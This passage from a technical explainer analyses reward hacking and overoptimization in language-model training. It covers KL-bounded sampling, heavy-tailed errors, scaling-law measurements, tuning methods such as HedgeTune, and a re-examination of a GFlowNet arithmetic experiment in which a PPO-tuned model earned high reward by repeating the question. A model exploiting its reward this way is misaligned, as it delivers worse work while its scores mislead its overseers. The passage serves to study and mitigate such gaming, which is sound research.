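They use this bound to explain why averaging several reward models can reduce hacking. If the models' errors cancel out on average, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models. Adding models doesn't remove errors they all share, such as scoring flattery too highly, and the researchers leave these systematic biases to future work.

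Another approach assumes that the developer knows the correlation ρ between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward with that correlation and calculate the worst one. The improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations of true reward, is at least

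ρ · m − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − m²)

where m is the policy's average proxy reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. The new policy may only produce outputs that the reference policy can produce.

In the three-class example, ρ is 0.998, which most developers would consider excellent. The bound guarantees a gain of 0.11 in true reward at β = 20 but allows a loss of 0.15 at β = 40. Both figures match what happens, because a true reward with only three possible values is almost completely determined by its mean, spread and correlation. The bound would be looser for realistic text.

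The bound is very sensitive to exploits because χ² squares the density ratios. When β increases from 20 to 40, the KL divergence rises from 0.53 to 2.76, while χ² rises from 1.4 to about 1,100. A developer who wants this guarantee should therefore penalize χ² directly, as Liu and colleagues do, and the resulting policy is not a tilted distribution.

### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

The guarantees above require the average of exp(β · e) or the chi-squared divergence to be finite. A few enormous errors can break these guarantees, and Kwa and colleagues explain how in their work on catastrophic Goodhart. Light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, become rarer at least exponentially fast as their size increases, while heavy-tailed errors become rarer more slowly.

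Their Theorems 1 and 3 rest on a simple construction. It raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and scales down the probabilities of all other outputs to compensate. The average score rises by at least about c, because a fraction c/t of the outputs now scores more than t.

The KL cost depends on the tail. Suppose the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail, and let c be 10:

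- With t = 1,000, the new policy scores above t in 1% of its answers. The average score rises by about 15, and the KL divergence is 0.15.
- With t = 1,000,000, it does so in 0.001% of its answers. The average score still rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003.

If the reference policy's scores instead had a light tail, exceeding t with probability exp(−t), the same construction would require about 10 nats of KL divergence in both cases. Theorem 2 proves that when the tail is light, a policy very close to the reference policy can't have a much higher average score.

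In the heavy-tailed case, almost all the answers are unchanged, so if true reward lies between 0 and 1, the second policy's average true reward is within 0.00001 of the reference policy's. The proxy reward can therefore rise arbitrarily high with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy and almost no improvement in true reward.

With a heavy-tailed proxy, Z = E_π0[exp(β · r)] is infinite at every positive β, so an exact sampler has no tilted distribution to sample from and the KL-penalized objective has no maximum. A real model has finitely many outputs, which makes Z finite, but the highest scores can still dominate it. The theorems prove that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

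#### When errors do no harm

Theorem 4 is the optimistic result. It shows that the expected true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks, provided that the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and that the true reward has no upper limit.

This is because the weight splits into two factors, exp(β · true) · exp(β · e). The second factor makes overrated outputs more likely, but when the error is independent of the true reward, those outputs are no worse on average than the rest. The sampler therefore gets the same true reward as it would with a perfect proxy at the same β. In the three-class example, if the error of 1 affected one answer in 10,000 at random, regardless of quality, the sampler's true reward would be 0.80 at β = 20 and would not fall at higher β.

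Actual exploits violate the independence assumption, because the tricks that raise the score often replace good work. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice, and they suspect this is why experiments find overoptimization even though reward models appear light-tailed.

The weaker assumption that the proxy is right on average at every level of true reward isn't enough either. In one of their counterexamples that meets this assumption, true reward has a standard normal distribution. Outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs have no error. An output with a proxy reward above 6 is over a million times more likely to be a mediocre output with a large positive error than an excellent one. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the outputs above it tends to zero,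 which is the average for outputs chosen at random.

Theorems 5 and 6 extend the analysis to choosing at random among the outputs above a proxy threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. Both again assume that the true reward and the error are independent. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, the average true reward returns to the reference policy's level as the threshold rises, because an extreme proxy score usually comes from an extreme error. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit. A quantilizer with a small q can therefore lose all its benefit under heavy-tailed errors, although its limit on expected harm still holds.

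#### How heavy are real tails?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each of two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and hence light-tailed, for the smaller model on random tokens and for Starling on the Llama texts. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were light-tailed. All these scores measure the whole proxy reward rather than its error alone, and a light-tailed proxy is evidence of light-tailed errors but not proof.

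Samples provide little information about the most extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring strings. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, and the Llama model gives it a log-probability of about −1,340. An optimizer that made the model use this string in 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.02.

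Using the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found, which scores 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers, also requires a large KL divergence from the reference model. If such a string has a reference probability of 10⁻⁶¹⁴⁴, using it in 1% of answers produces a divergence of about 141 nats and raises the average score by 0.26. So the gibberish doesn't demonstrate the gains at low KL divergence that the heavy-tail theorems describe.

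### Why bounded rewards can still be hacked

If the proxy reward has a fixed range, rare outputs can't score high enough to raise the average much. For a range of 0 to 1, no policy can raise the average by more than √(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 0.01 allows a gain of at most about 0.07. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a similar limit for unbounded rewards whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The gain is at most σ · √(2 · KL), where σ is the standard deviation of that normal distribution. The same limit applies to the proxy's errors. If σ is 0.1 for the errors, a policy with a KL divergence of 8 can increase the average error by at most 0.4.

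These limits rule out large gains when the KL divergence is negligible, but they allow ordinary reward hacking. In the three-class example, all rewards are between 0 and 1, and a third of the sampler's answers are exploits at β = 40. The KL divergence there is 2.76, which gives a limit of 1.17. Because this is larger than the whole reward range, it doesn't rule out any possible gain.

Most reward models also have no built-in range because, as Mroueh points out, they usually end in a linear layer that can output any number. Developers can clip the scores, but Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can introduce errors. For example, if a trading system's profits were clipped, a large loss would get the same score as a ruinous one.

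## Does true quality still peak and then fall?

As the inverse temperature β increases, an exact sampler's expected true reward often rises, peaks and then falls, much as it does under best-of-n and reinforcement learning. A low β keeps the sampler on the rising side of the curve, but stopping a maximizer early does the same. When the proxy reward is too high for outputs that the reference policy already produces often, true reward can fall from the start.

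### The original measurements

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, OpenAI, 2022), which used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict its choices. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

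Two simple curves fit the gold reward well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold reward is

- d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n
- d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their gold reward peaked later and higher. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at e² (about 7.4) times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10).

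Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. The researchers therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much two methods have optimized. The methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although gold reward peaked somewhat higher with reinforcement learning. A fair test of a sampler against a maximizer would need to plot gold reward against both KL divergence and proxy reward.

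#### The KL penalty made no measurable difference

In separate runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, a penalty raised the proxy reward that training could reach but did not measurably raise the gold reward. Its effect on gold reward resembled that of stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

This matters for samplers because an exact tilted distribution has the highest possible proxy reward for its KL divergence. In these runs, getting closer to that maximum raised proxy reward with no detectable improvement in quality. The experiment didn't include a GFlowNet, and the PPO runs may have ended far from their optimum, so we can't tell from it how an exact sampler would have done.

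#### Noise alone does not cause a fall

Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. The expected true reward then rises in a straight line with the proxy reward, at a rate of

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of every extra point of proxy reward is a gain in true quality. Selection is then less efficient because it also favors noise, but it never makes the outputs worse. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to a different kind of error, in which the reward model scores outputs unlike its training data and a pattern it learned no longer holds. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, but an optimized model could write answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

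True quality also peaks and then falls in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's comparisons and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted them with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

### What determines the slope

For an exact sampler, the slope of the curve has a simple formula. It takes two steps to derive:

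1. In the tilted distribution, a small increase in β changes π(y) at the rate π(y) · (r(y) − E[r]), so outputs that score above the current average become more likely and the rest become less likely.
2. Multiplying by the true reward and adding up over all outputs gives
 slope of E[true] = E[true · (r − E[r])] = Cov(true, r)

The covariance is positive if, among the outputs the sampler currently produces, those with higher scores tend to be better. In the earlier three-class example (good answers, ordinary answers and a rare exploit), the slope is +0.0026 at β = 10, because most of the variation in score is between ordinary and good answers, which the proxy ranks correctly. At β = 20, few ordinary answers remain and most of the variation is between good answers and the exploit, so the slope is −0.0013. The slope crosses zero just above β = 15.

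Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tried to prove that such a curve can turn at most once. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

- No two outputs have the same proxy reward. Each output's score can then be replaced by its percentile, so that scores under the reference policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
- A single setting controls the strength of optimization, and raising it always increases the odds of a higher-ranked output relative to a lower-ranked one. This is true of β in the tilted distribution and of n in best-of-n.
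- The true reward has an upper and a lower limit.

They conclude that the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point, which leaves four possible shapes. For a tilted sampler, the slope formula separates them:

| Shape of true reward as β rises | Covariance with the proxy under the reference policy | Among the very highest scores, a higher score means |
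|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | positive | better outputs |
| Rise, then fall (reward hacking) | positive | worse outputs |
| Fall, then rise ("reward grokking") | negative | better outputs |
| Immediate decline | negative | worse outputs |

#### A curve can turn twice

The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the top 0.1% of outputs by proxy score, 0 for the rest of the top 5%, 1 for outputs between the top 5% and the median, and 0 below the median. This satisfies all three assumptions, but under best-of-n the expected true reward rises from 0.45 for a single draw to 0.75 at n = 5, falls to 0.10 at n = 100, and rises again to 0.99 at n = 5,000. Tilting by percentile gives almost the same sequence, with 0.71, 0.10 and 0.99 at β = 5, 100 and 5,000.

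The gap is in the proof, which applies a result about how often a fixed function changes sign to a function that changes with the strength of optimization. For tilting and best-of-n, the conclusion still holds if the average true reward at each percentile has at most one turning point, for instance if it rises up to some percentile and falls above it. The slope formula holds without this condition.

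#### What a softer sampler changes

β determines where on the curve a sampler ends up, and has no effect on the curve's shape. In the three-class example, lowering β from 40 to 10 helps because 40 is well past the peak, but lowering it further to 5 gives up improvements that were real. A softer sampler can therefore delay hacking or reduce it, but whether a particular β is soft enough depends on the errors in the proxy. If the curve declines from the start, the best setting is β = 0, which means no reward training at all.

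### Finding the peak without training a model

Khalaf and colleagues studied methods that choose among finished outputs, because testing many strengths of optimization with these methods takes little compute. One is soft best-of-n, which picks among n outputs at random with weights exp(β · r), where r is an output's reward. It approaches ordinary best-of-n as β grows. Its drawback is that developers have to choose both n and β.

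Their own method, best-of-Poisson, has only one setting, μ. The program draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many outputs. If u is an output's percentile, its density ratio relative to the reference policy is

(μ · u + 1) · exp(μ · (u − 1))

The exponential factor makes best-of-Poisson very similar to a tilted distribution, which has the lowest possible KL divergence from the reference policy for a given average percentile. When the researchers matched the two at the same average percentile, best-of-Poisson's KL divergence was at most 0.007 higher. With μ = 10, for example, the program draws 11 outputs on average and returns one whose percentile averages 91. A tilted distribution with β of about 11.1 has the same average, and both have a KL divergence of about 1.41.

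This closeness applies to tilting by percentile, not by raw score. Percentile tilting depends only on how answers rank, so even an exploit that outscores good answers by 26 points becomes at most about β times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Best-of-Poisson has a similar cap, μ + 1, which a developer can calculate without knowing the highest score.

#### HedgeTune

To choose the setting, Khalaf and colleagues wrote an algorithm called HedgeTune:

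1. Draw outputs from the reference policy and score each with both the proxy and a gold reward.
2. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles.
3. For any candidate setting, reweight these outputs to estimate the slope of the expected true reward.
4. Search for the setting at which the slope is zero.

For soft best-of-n with a fixed n, the slope is again the covariance between true reward and percentile, so the search stops where higher-ranked responses no longer tend to have higher true reward. The algorithm requires gold scores only once and no access to the model's internals.

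However, this method can only correct for errors that appear in the calibration data. If the calibration set missed the exploit in the three-class example, as 1,000 reference answers probably would, the estimated covariance would be positive at every β and the search would never stop. The search can also fail when the curve turns twice. In the percentile example above, it could settle on n = 4 and miss the much better results at n = 5,000, or even land on the low point between them.

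### Experiments with soft selection

Khalaf and colleagues first tested a case in which they controlled the error in the proxy reward. They generated 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The true reward equaled the proxy reward except among the top-scoring responses, where they made the true reward fall as the proxy rose. Under both best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, the true reward eventually fell as the number of draws increased. Even when only the top 5% of responses had the error, soft best-of-n with a tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around n = 50.

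The second test used learned rewards. A reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold reward. The proxies were much smaller models, with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of the gold model's preferences. In half the conditions, the researchers reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where hacking appeared, tuned soft best-of-n reached the peak gold reward without the later decline. With some proxies, any selection lowered the gold reward, so the reference policy did best. Most of the benefit came from knowing how strongly to select, which required access to the gold reward.

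Aminian and colleagues also found that softening best-of-n reduces overoptimization and helps most when the reward model is poor. In their theory, the relevant measure of the proxy's error depends on β. At β = 0, the measure is the mean squared error under the reference policy, so rare mistakes hardly affect it. As β grows, the measure rises toward the square of the largest error on any output.

#### Tilting and best-of-n with a larger gold model

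The most direct comparison between tilting and best-of-n comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold reward was a 70-billion-parameter model, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 preference comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses, reweighted them by exp(β · r), where r is the proxy's reward, and recorded the highest gold reward that any β reached. They did the same for best-of-n, varying n.

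Under both methods, the peak gold reward rose with the amount of preference data, M, roughly in line with √(log M), so softer selection did not change how the benefit of extra data grew. Across five combinations of proxy size and label noise, this formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation, with the two methods never more than one percentage point apart.

A simple model explains the slow growth. If true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a developer learns about them only through M comparisons, no policy can gain more than

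σ · √(2 · min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the chance that any given response is relevant to the current prompt. Once the KL divergence exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons contain no more information to exploit. Even with p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that limit only from 7.1 to 13.3, and the largest possible gain by 37%. Aouad and colleagues therefore suggest letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of preference data. This limit applies to samplers and maximizers alike.

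The experiment provides limited evidence about hacking for two reasons. The published results for tilting show how high the gold reward peaks but not how steeply it falls after the peak. Also, an exploit that the reference policy produces less than once in 12,000 responses would be missing from more than half of the response pools, but a trained sampler could still learn to produce it.

### Rare errors and common errors

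A small calculation by Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows how much depends on where the proxy goes wrong. There are only five possible outputs, so every expected reward is exact. Two proxies share the same reference policy and true rewards:

| Output | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy with rare errors | Proxy with a common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
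| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The first proxy badly overrates d and e, which together make up 4% of the reference policy's outputs. The second overrates a, a worthless output that the reference policy produces half the time. Tilting toward each proxy gives:

| β | Rare errors: proxy reward | Rare errors: true reward | Common error: proxy reward | Common error: true reward |
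|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.09 |

With rare errors, tilting first replaces a with b and c, and the true reward more than doubles. It peaks near β = 6 and then falls as d and e replace them. With the common error, the true reward falls immediately, and no positive β improves on the reference policy. The slope formula predicts both results because the covariance between true and proxy reward under the reference policy is +0.10 for the first proxy and −0.03 for the second.

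Best-of-n follows the same two patterns. When errors are rare, its true reward peaks at 0.68 with n = 8, then falls toward 0.10 as n grows. That peak is slightly above the sampler's best result, so in this example a well-chosen n is a little better than a well-chosen β.

The common error does harm sooner, but it is much easier to find. Anyone who checked a dozen ordinary outputs would almost certainly see a worthless one with a score of 0.90, but about 60% of the time they would see neither d nor e. Sampling at a low β therefore works best against the errors that ordinary testing tends to miss, and it does little about large, frequent errors that testing should catch.

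Distance from the reference policy doesn't measure this risk well. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, where the proxy overrates one. One policy has a KL divergence of 0.280 from the reference policy but cuts the overrated output's share from 33% to 15%. Another has a KL divergence of only 0.013 but raises that share to 40%.

### Changing the reward instead

If the peak comes from errors in the proxy, correcting them can move or remove the peak. In the three-class example, subtracting 0.2 from the exploit's score would make it equal to the good answers' score. The odds of the exploit against the good answers would then stay at the reference policy's 1 to 6,000 at every β, and the true reward would never fall.

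Gao and colleagues calculated the value of collecting new human judgments during training and fitting a new reward model to them. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, their fitted curve implies an extra gain in gold reward of b · d · log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that distances add up. The new judgments are essential, because repeated rounds against an unchanged proxy only raise the effective β.

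#### Distrusting unfamiliar outputs

*From Curiosity to Caution* corrects scores without new human judgments. Its method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features, using ordinary responses from the language model. The network's prediction error is larger on unusual text than on familiar text, so it can serve as a penalty. The corrected score is the proxy reward minus a multiple of this error.

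The researchers tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and best-of-n up to n = 512. They trained the penalty only on GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems, but also tried it on harder math problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
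|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the fall on GSM8K. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. But the last row suggests the reward model contributed little. On GSM8K, using it with the penalty scored about one point higher than using the penalty alone, and on the other two tasks the penalty alone worked better. Much of the improvement came from preferring typical answers in the expected format.

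All of these comparisons use best-of-n, so they don't show whether the penalty would help a tilted sampler as much. In principle it should, since a penalty of size s divides an output's odds by exp(β · s). At high β, the penalty would also suppress good answers that are unusual.

#### Weighting several models

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, start from the tilted distribution and add an exponent to the reference policy:

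π(y) ∝ π0(y)^α · exp(β · r(y))

An α above 1 favors outputs that are likely under the reference policy, and a negative β penalizes a high proxy reward. With more models, each gets its own weight. The researchers tune the weights to maximize the average gold reward on a small calibration set.

Their first experiment sampled from the target exactly. The model answered multiple-choice questions about pictures, with at most five options each, so the researchers could calculate every probability. They paired it with artificial proxies that rewarded the correct option at various rates, tuned the weights on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others. Sampling from the model alone gave 63.4% accuracy, and always taking its most likely option gave 66.1%. Relying only on an unreliable proxy lowered accuracy to the proxy's own level. With tuned weights, accuracy fell as the proxy got worse, but only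 to about the level of the model alone. When the proxy was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, tuning with α = 1 and no negative weights set β to zero. Wang and colleagues describe that restricted version as essentially HedgeTune. Allowing negative weights raised accuracy again, because a proxy that is reliably wrong helps to rule options out.

This is clear evidence that an exact sampler can avoid harm from a bad proxy, but it took 200 questions with known answers to find out that β should be set to zero.

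In the second experiment, one of four small language models wrote up to 200 candidate answers to each GSM8K problem. All four models scored each candidate by the average likelihood of its tokens. The researchers again tuned the weights on 200 problems and tested them on the rest. The accuracies below are averages over 20 to 200 candidates.

| Model writing the answers | Plain sampling | Tuned weights, sampling | Tuned weights, top candidate | Strongest best-of-n baseline |
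|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 60.1% | 62.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 64.2% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 76.9% | 75.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 84.5% |

The gains over plain sampling are large for the three weaker models, but most of the improvement comes from using stronger models to score the candidates. When Gemma wrote the answers, for example, Phi's scores received a weight of 33.9 and Gemma's own a weight close to zero. For the three weaker models, sampling with tuned weights beat the strongest best-of-n baseline by only about one point or less, and taking the top candidate beat it by 1.4 to 3.4 points. When Phi wrote the answers, neither method beat the baseline.

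Adding more models also helps less if they make the same mistakes. In a simplified version of the theory, ten equally good models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 help only as much as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them helps more than two independent ones would.

With the weights tuned, taking the top candidate was more accurate than sampling for all four models, by 0.4 to 2.6 points. Sampling offered no extra protection there, and it sometimes returned an answer that the corrected score had rightly ranked lower.

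## What did the first language-model experiment show?

In the arithmetic experiment by Hu and colleagues, a GFlowNet-tuned model solved far more problems than a PPO-tuned one, which had learned to exploit the reward. But the GFlowNet's training began with 50 correct solutions in its store of past outputs, and without them it scored slightly below PPO. The published reward scores also imply that a model that sampled exactly in proportion to reward would have exploited the reward.

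### The task and the reward

Hu and colleagues gave problems such as 6 − 0 − 4 − 8 to GPT-J, the model from their random-number experiment. Whenever the model wrote an equals sign, a calculator evaluated the expression just before the sign and added the result to the text. The calculator handled only two numbers at a time, so the model had to plan a series of steps, such as "6 − 0 = 6, 6 − 4 = 2, 2 − 8 = −6". The untuned GPT-J then read the question and the steps and wrote the final answer.

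The training data had 1,000 questions with answers but no steps, and 50 demonstrations that included the steps. All of them used three or four numbers. The test added questions with five numbers to see whether the method also worked on longer problems.

The reward was a language model's likelihood for the reasoning and the correct answer together:

R(reasoning) = p(reasoning | question) · p(correct answer | question, reasoning)

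This has the form of a tilted distribution with β = 1. The first factor acts as the reference policy, and the logarithm of the second acts as the proxy reward. During training, Hu and colleagues lowered a reward temperature T from 1.1 to 0.5. The target is proportional to R^(1/T), so by the end it was proportional to R².

The same GPT-J supplied the likelihoods, and it sometimes gave wrong reasoning a very high score. To reduce this problem, the researchers put three worked examples before each question when they computed the reward, which they report improved the scores "to some extent". The true reward in this experiment is whether the final answer is right, so the gap between proxy and true reward is easy to see.

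| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model, no examples | 10.2% | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| Untuned model, 20 examples in the prompt | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

### How PPO exploited the reward

When asked for 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, the PPO-tuned model wrote "8 + 7 + 2 + 7" and stopped. It left out the equals sign, so the calculator never ran, but the reward model scored this output well above a correct solution. Given a question with five numbers, the model wrote only the start of it, "7 − 5 +", and this output also scored higher than the correct steps.

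Language models tend to give repeated text a high probability. The reward also favors short outputs, because every token multiplies it by a probability below one. The correct solution to 8 + 7 + 2 + 7 takes about 17 tokens, and the repetition takes about 7. If each token had a probability of 80%, the solution would have a combined probability of 2% and the repetition 21%. Skipping the steps makes the correct answer harder to predict, but that may lower the reward less than writing them out would.

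This is reward hacking, since the outputs got high scores through an error in the proxy. It's less clear that it was overoptimization. PPO's accuracy was higher than the untuned model's at all three lengths, and Hu and colleagues don't report accuracies from earlier in training, which would show whether accuracy had peaked and then fallen. They also don't report what share of PPO's outputs were repetitions.

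The exploit also appears in newer models. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to meet requirements that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers in an answer. When they added a bonus for likelihood, the average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens. The share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 71% to 18%, and a language-model judge's quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91 out of 10. Their bonus used the average likelihood per token, which doesn't penalize length, so the model produced long repetitions. Hu and colleagues' reward multiplies the probabilities instead, which penalizes length and explains why PPO's repetitions were short.

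Yoon and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the reward. They gave a fixed bonus to responses whose likelihood fell within a normal range and no reward at all to responses above that range. Quality then stayed at 4.01, and the share of prompts whose requirements the model met rose from 22.2% to 28.8%. They also tried strengthening the KL penalty, which corresponds to lowering β, in training that rewarded only the program's checks. A strong enough penalty restored the original quality, but the model then met the requirements for only 23.0% of prompts, so almost all the benefit of training was lost.

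Another option is to leave the likelihood of the reasoning out of the reward. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies rewards based on how likely the reference answer is once the model has written its reasoning. Under this kind of reward, repetition gets no reward for being predictable. Correct steps that end in "= 24" should score well because they make the answer 24 easy to predict.

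### An exact sampler would have repeated the question too

Hu and colleagues credit the GFlowNet's success to matching the entire distribution, but their own appendix contradicts this explanation. The appendix prints log R for three pairs of outputs, one from each method:

| Question | PPO's output | log R, PPO's output | log R, correct steps | Odds for PPO's output at T = 1 | Odds at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
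| 1 − 9 + 8 | 1 − 9 − 8 | −13.17 | −27.75 | 2.1 million to 1 | 4.6 trillion to 1 |
| 8 + 7 + 2 + 7 | 8 + 7 + 2 + 7 | −2.39 | −11.72 | 11,000 to 1 | 130 million to 1 |
| 7 − 5 + 8 − 0 − 6 | 7 − 5 + | −1.22 | −7.99 | 870 to 1 | 760,000 to 1 |

The last two columns follow from the definition of the target. In the third pair, the scores differ by 6.77, and e^6.77 is about 870. An exact sampler at T = 1 would therefore write "7 − 5 +" 870 times as often as the correct steps. At the final temperature of 0.5, the odds are squared. (The first pair may contain a misprint: Hu and colleagues show the same two scores in their conference slides, but for the question 1 − 9 − 8.)

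Each question has several correct solutions because the steps can be ordered in more than one way, but too few for their combined probability to outweigh the exploit's. In the third case, the most favorable of the three, matching the probability of that single exploit would take 870 equally likely correct solutions at T = 1 and 760,000 at T = 0.5. The trained GFlowNet did well because it had not matched its target distribution.

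In the random-number experiment, the reward described exactly the distribution the researchers wanted, so a model succeeded by matching it closely. For arithmetic, Hu and colleagues measured accuracy but not how closely the model matched the target distribution, and a close match would have meant failure.

The accuracy figures are also weak evidence of how the model spreads its probability across outputs. The GFlowNet's settings list an evaluation temperature of 0.1, which raises the odds between any two next tokens to the tenth power. If the model gave one token 60% and another 40%, the first would be drawn 98% of the time. The researchers then combined ten samples into one answer. The test therefore measured something close to the accuracy of the model's most likely solution, which can be correct even if many of its less likely outputs are not.

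### Fifty correct solutions

Hu and colleagues placed the 50 demonstrations in the replay buffer, the GFlowNet's store of past outputs. They also tested smaller numbers of demonstrations:

| Training | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet, no demonstrations | 22.6% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| GFlowNet, 10 demonstrations | 58.6% | 52.3% | 20.2% |
| GFlowNet, 25 demonstrations | 48.8% | 56.8% | 24.6% |
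| GFlowNet, 50 demonstrations | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |

Without demonstrations, the GFlowNet scored below PPO at every question length. The difference is small, and the figures are noisy. On three-number questions, for example, 25 demonstrations gave a worse result than 10. But the first row gives no evidence that the sampling objective helped by itself. On questions with four or five numbers, the model was about as accurate as before training. Hu and colleagues suggest that good reasoning becomes very hard to find when the buffer starts without any.

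PPO does not appear to have had the same help. The appendix gives its batch size, learning rate, clipping range and KL coefficient, but mentions no demonstrations. PPO learns from the current model's own outputs, so it can't simply draw on a buffer of stored solutions. The researchers could have started it from the supervised model, which was trained on worked solutions and got 72.1% of the three-number questions right. A model that already used the calculator reliably might still have returned to repetition, since repetition scored higher, but the experiment doesn't test this.

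The demonstrations don't fully explain the result either. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions reached 19.6% on four-number questions, while the GFlowNet reached 75.4%, so training on the 1,000 questions without steps evidently added a great deal. The experiment is good evidence that this loss can build on a few correct solutions much better than imitation can. This useful property comes from learning on stored outputs, which path consistency learning, the equivalent reinforcement-learning method, can also do.

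It is unclear why the repetitions never took over. Training ran for 1,000 steps with 512 outputs each, so the model had many chances to write one, and the loss would have raised the probability of any it wrote. Perhaps the demonstrations moved the model toward using the calculator so quickly that it rarely repeated a question. Longer training might have brought the exploit back. A five-token minimum length may also have helped prevent it, since "7 − 5 +" has only about four tokens. Hu and colleagues list that minimum among the GFlowNet's settings but not PPO's.

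#### Seeding in other experiments

A second experiment in the same paper shows a similar dependence on the starting buffer. The task was to label sentences about movies as subjective or objective after writing a short reason. This time GPT-J wrote the initial reasons itself, so the buffer contained no human demonstrations.

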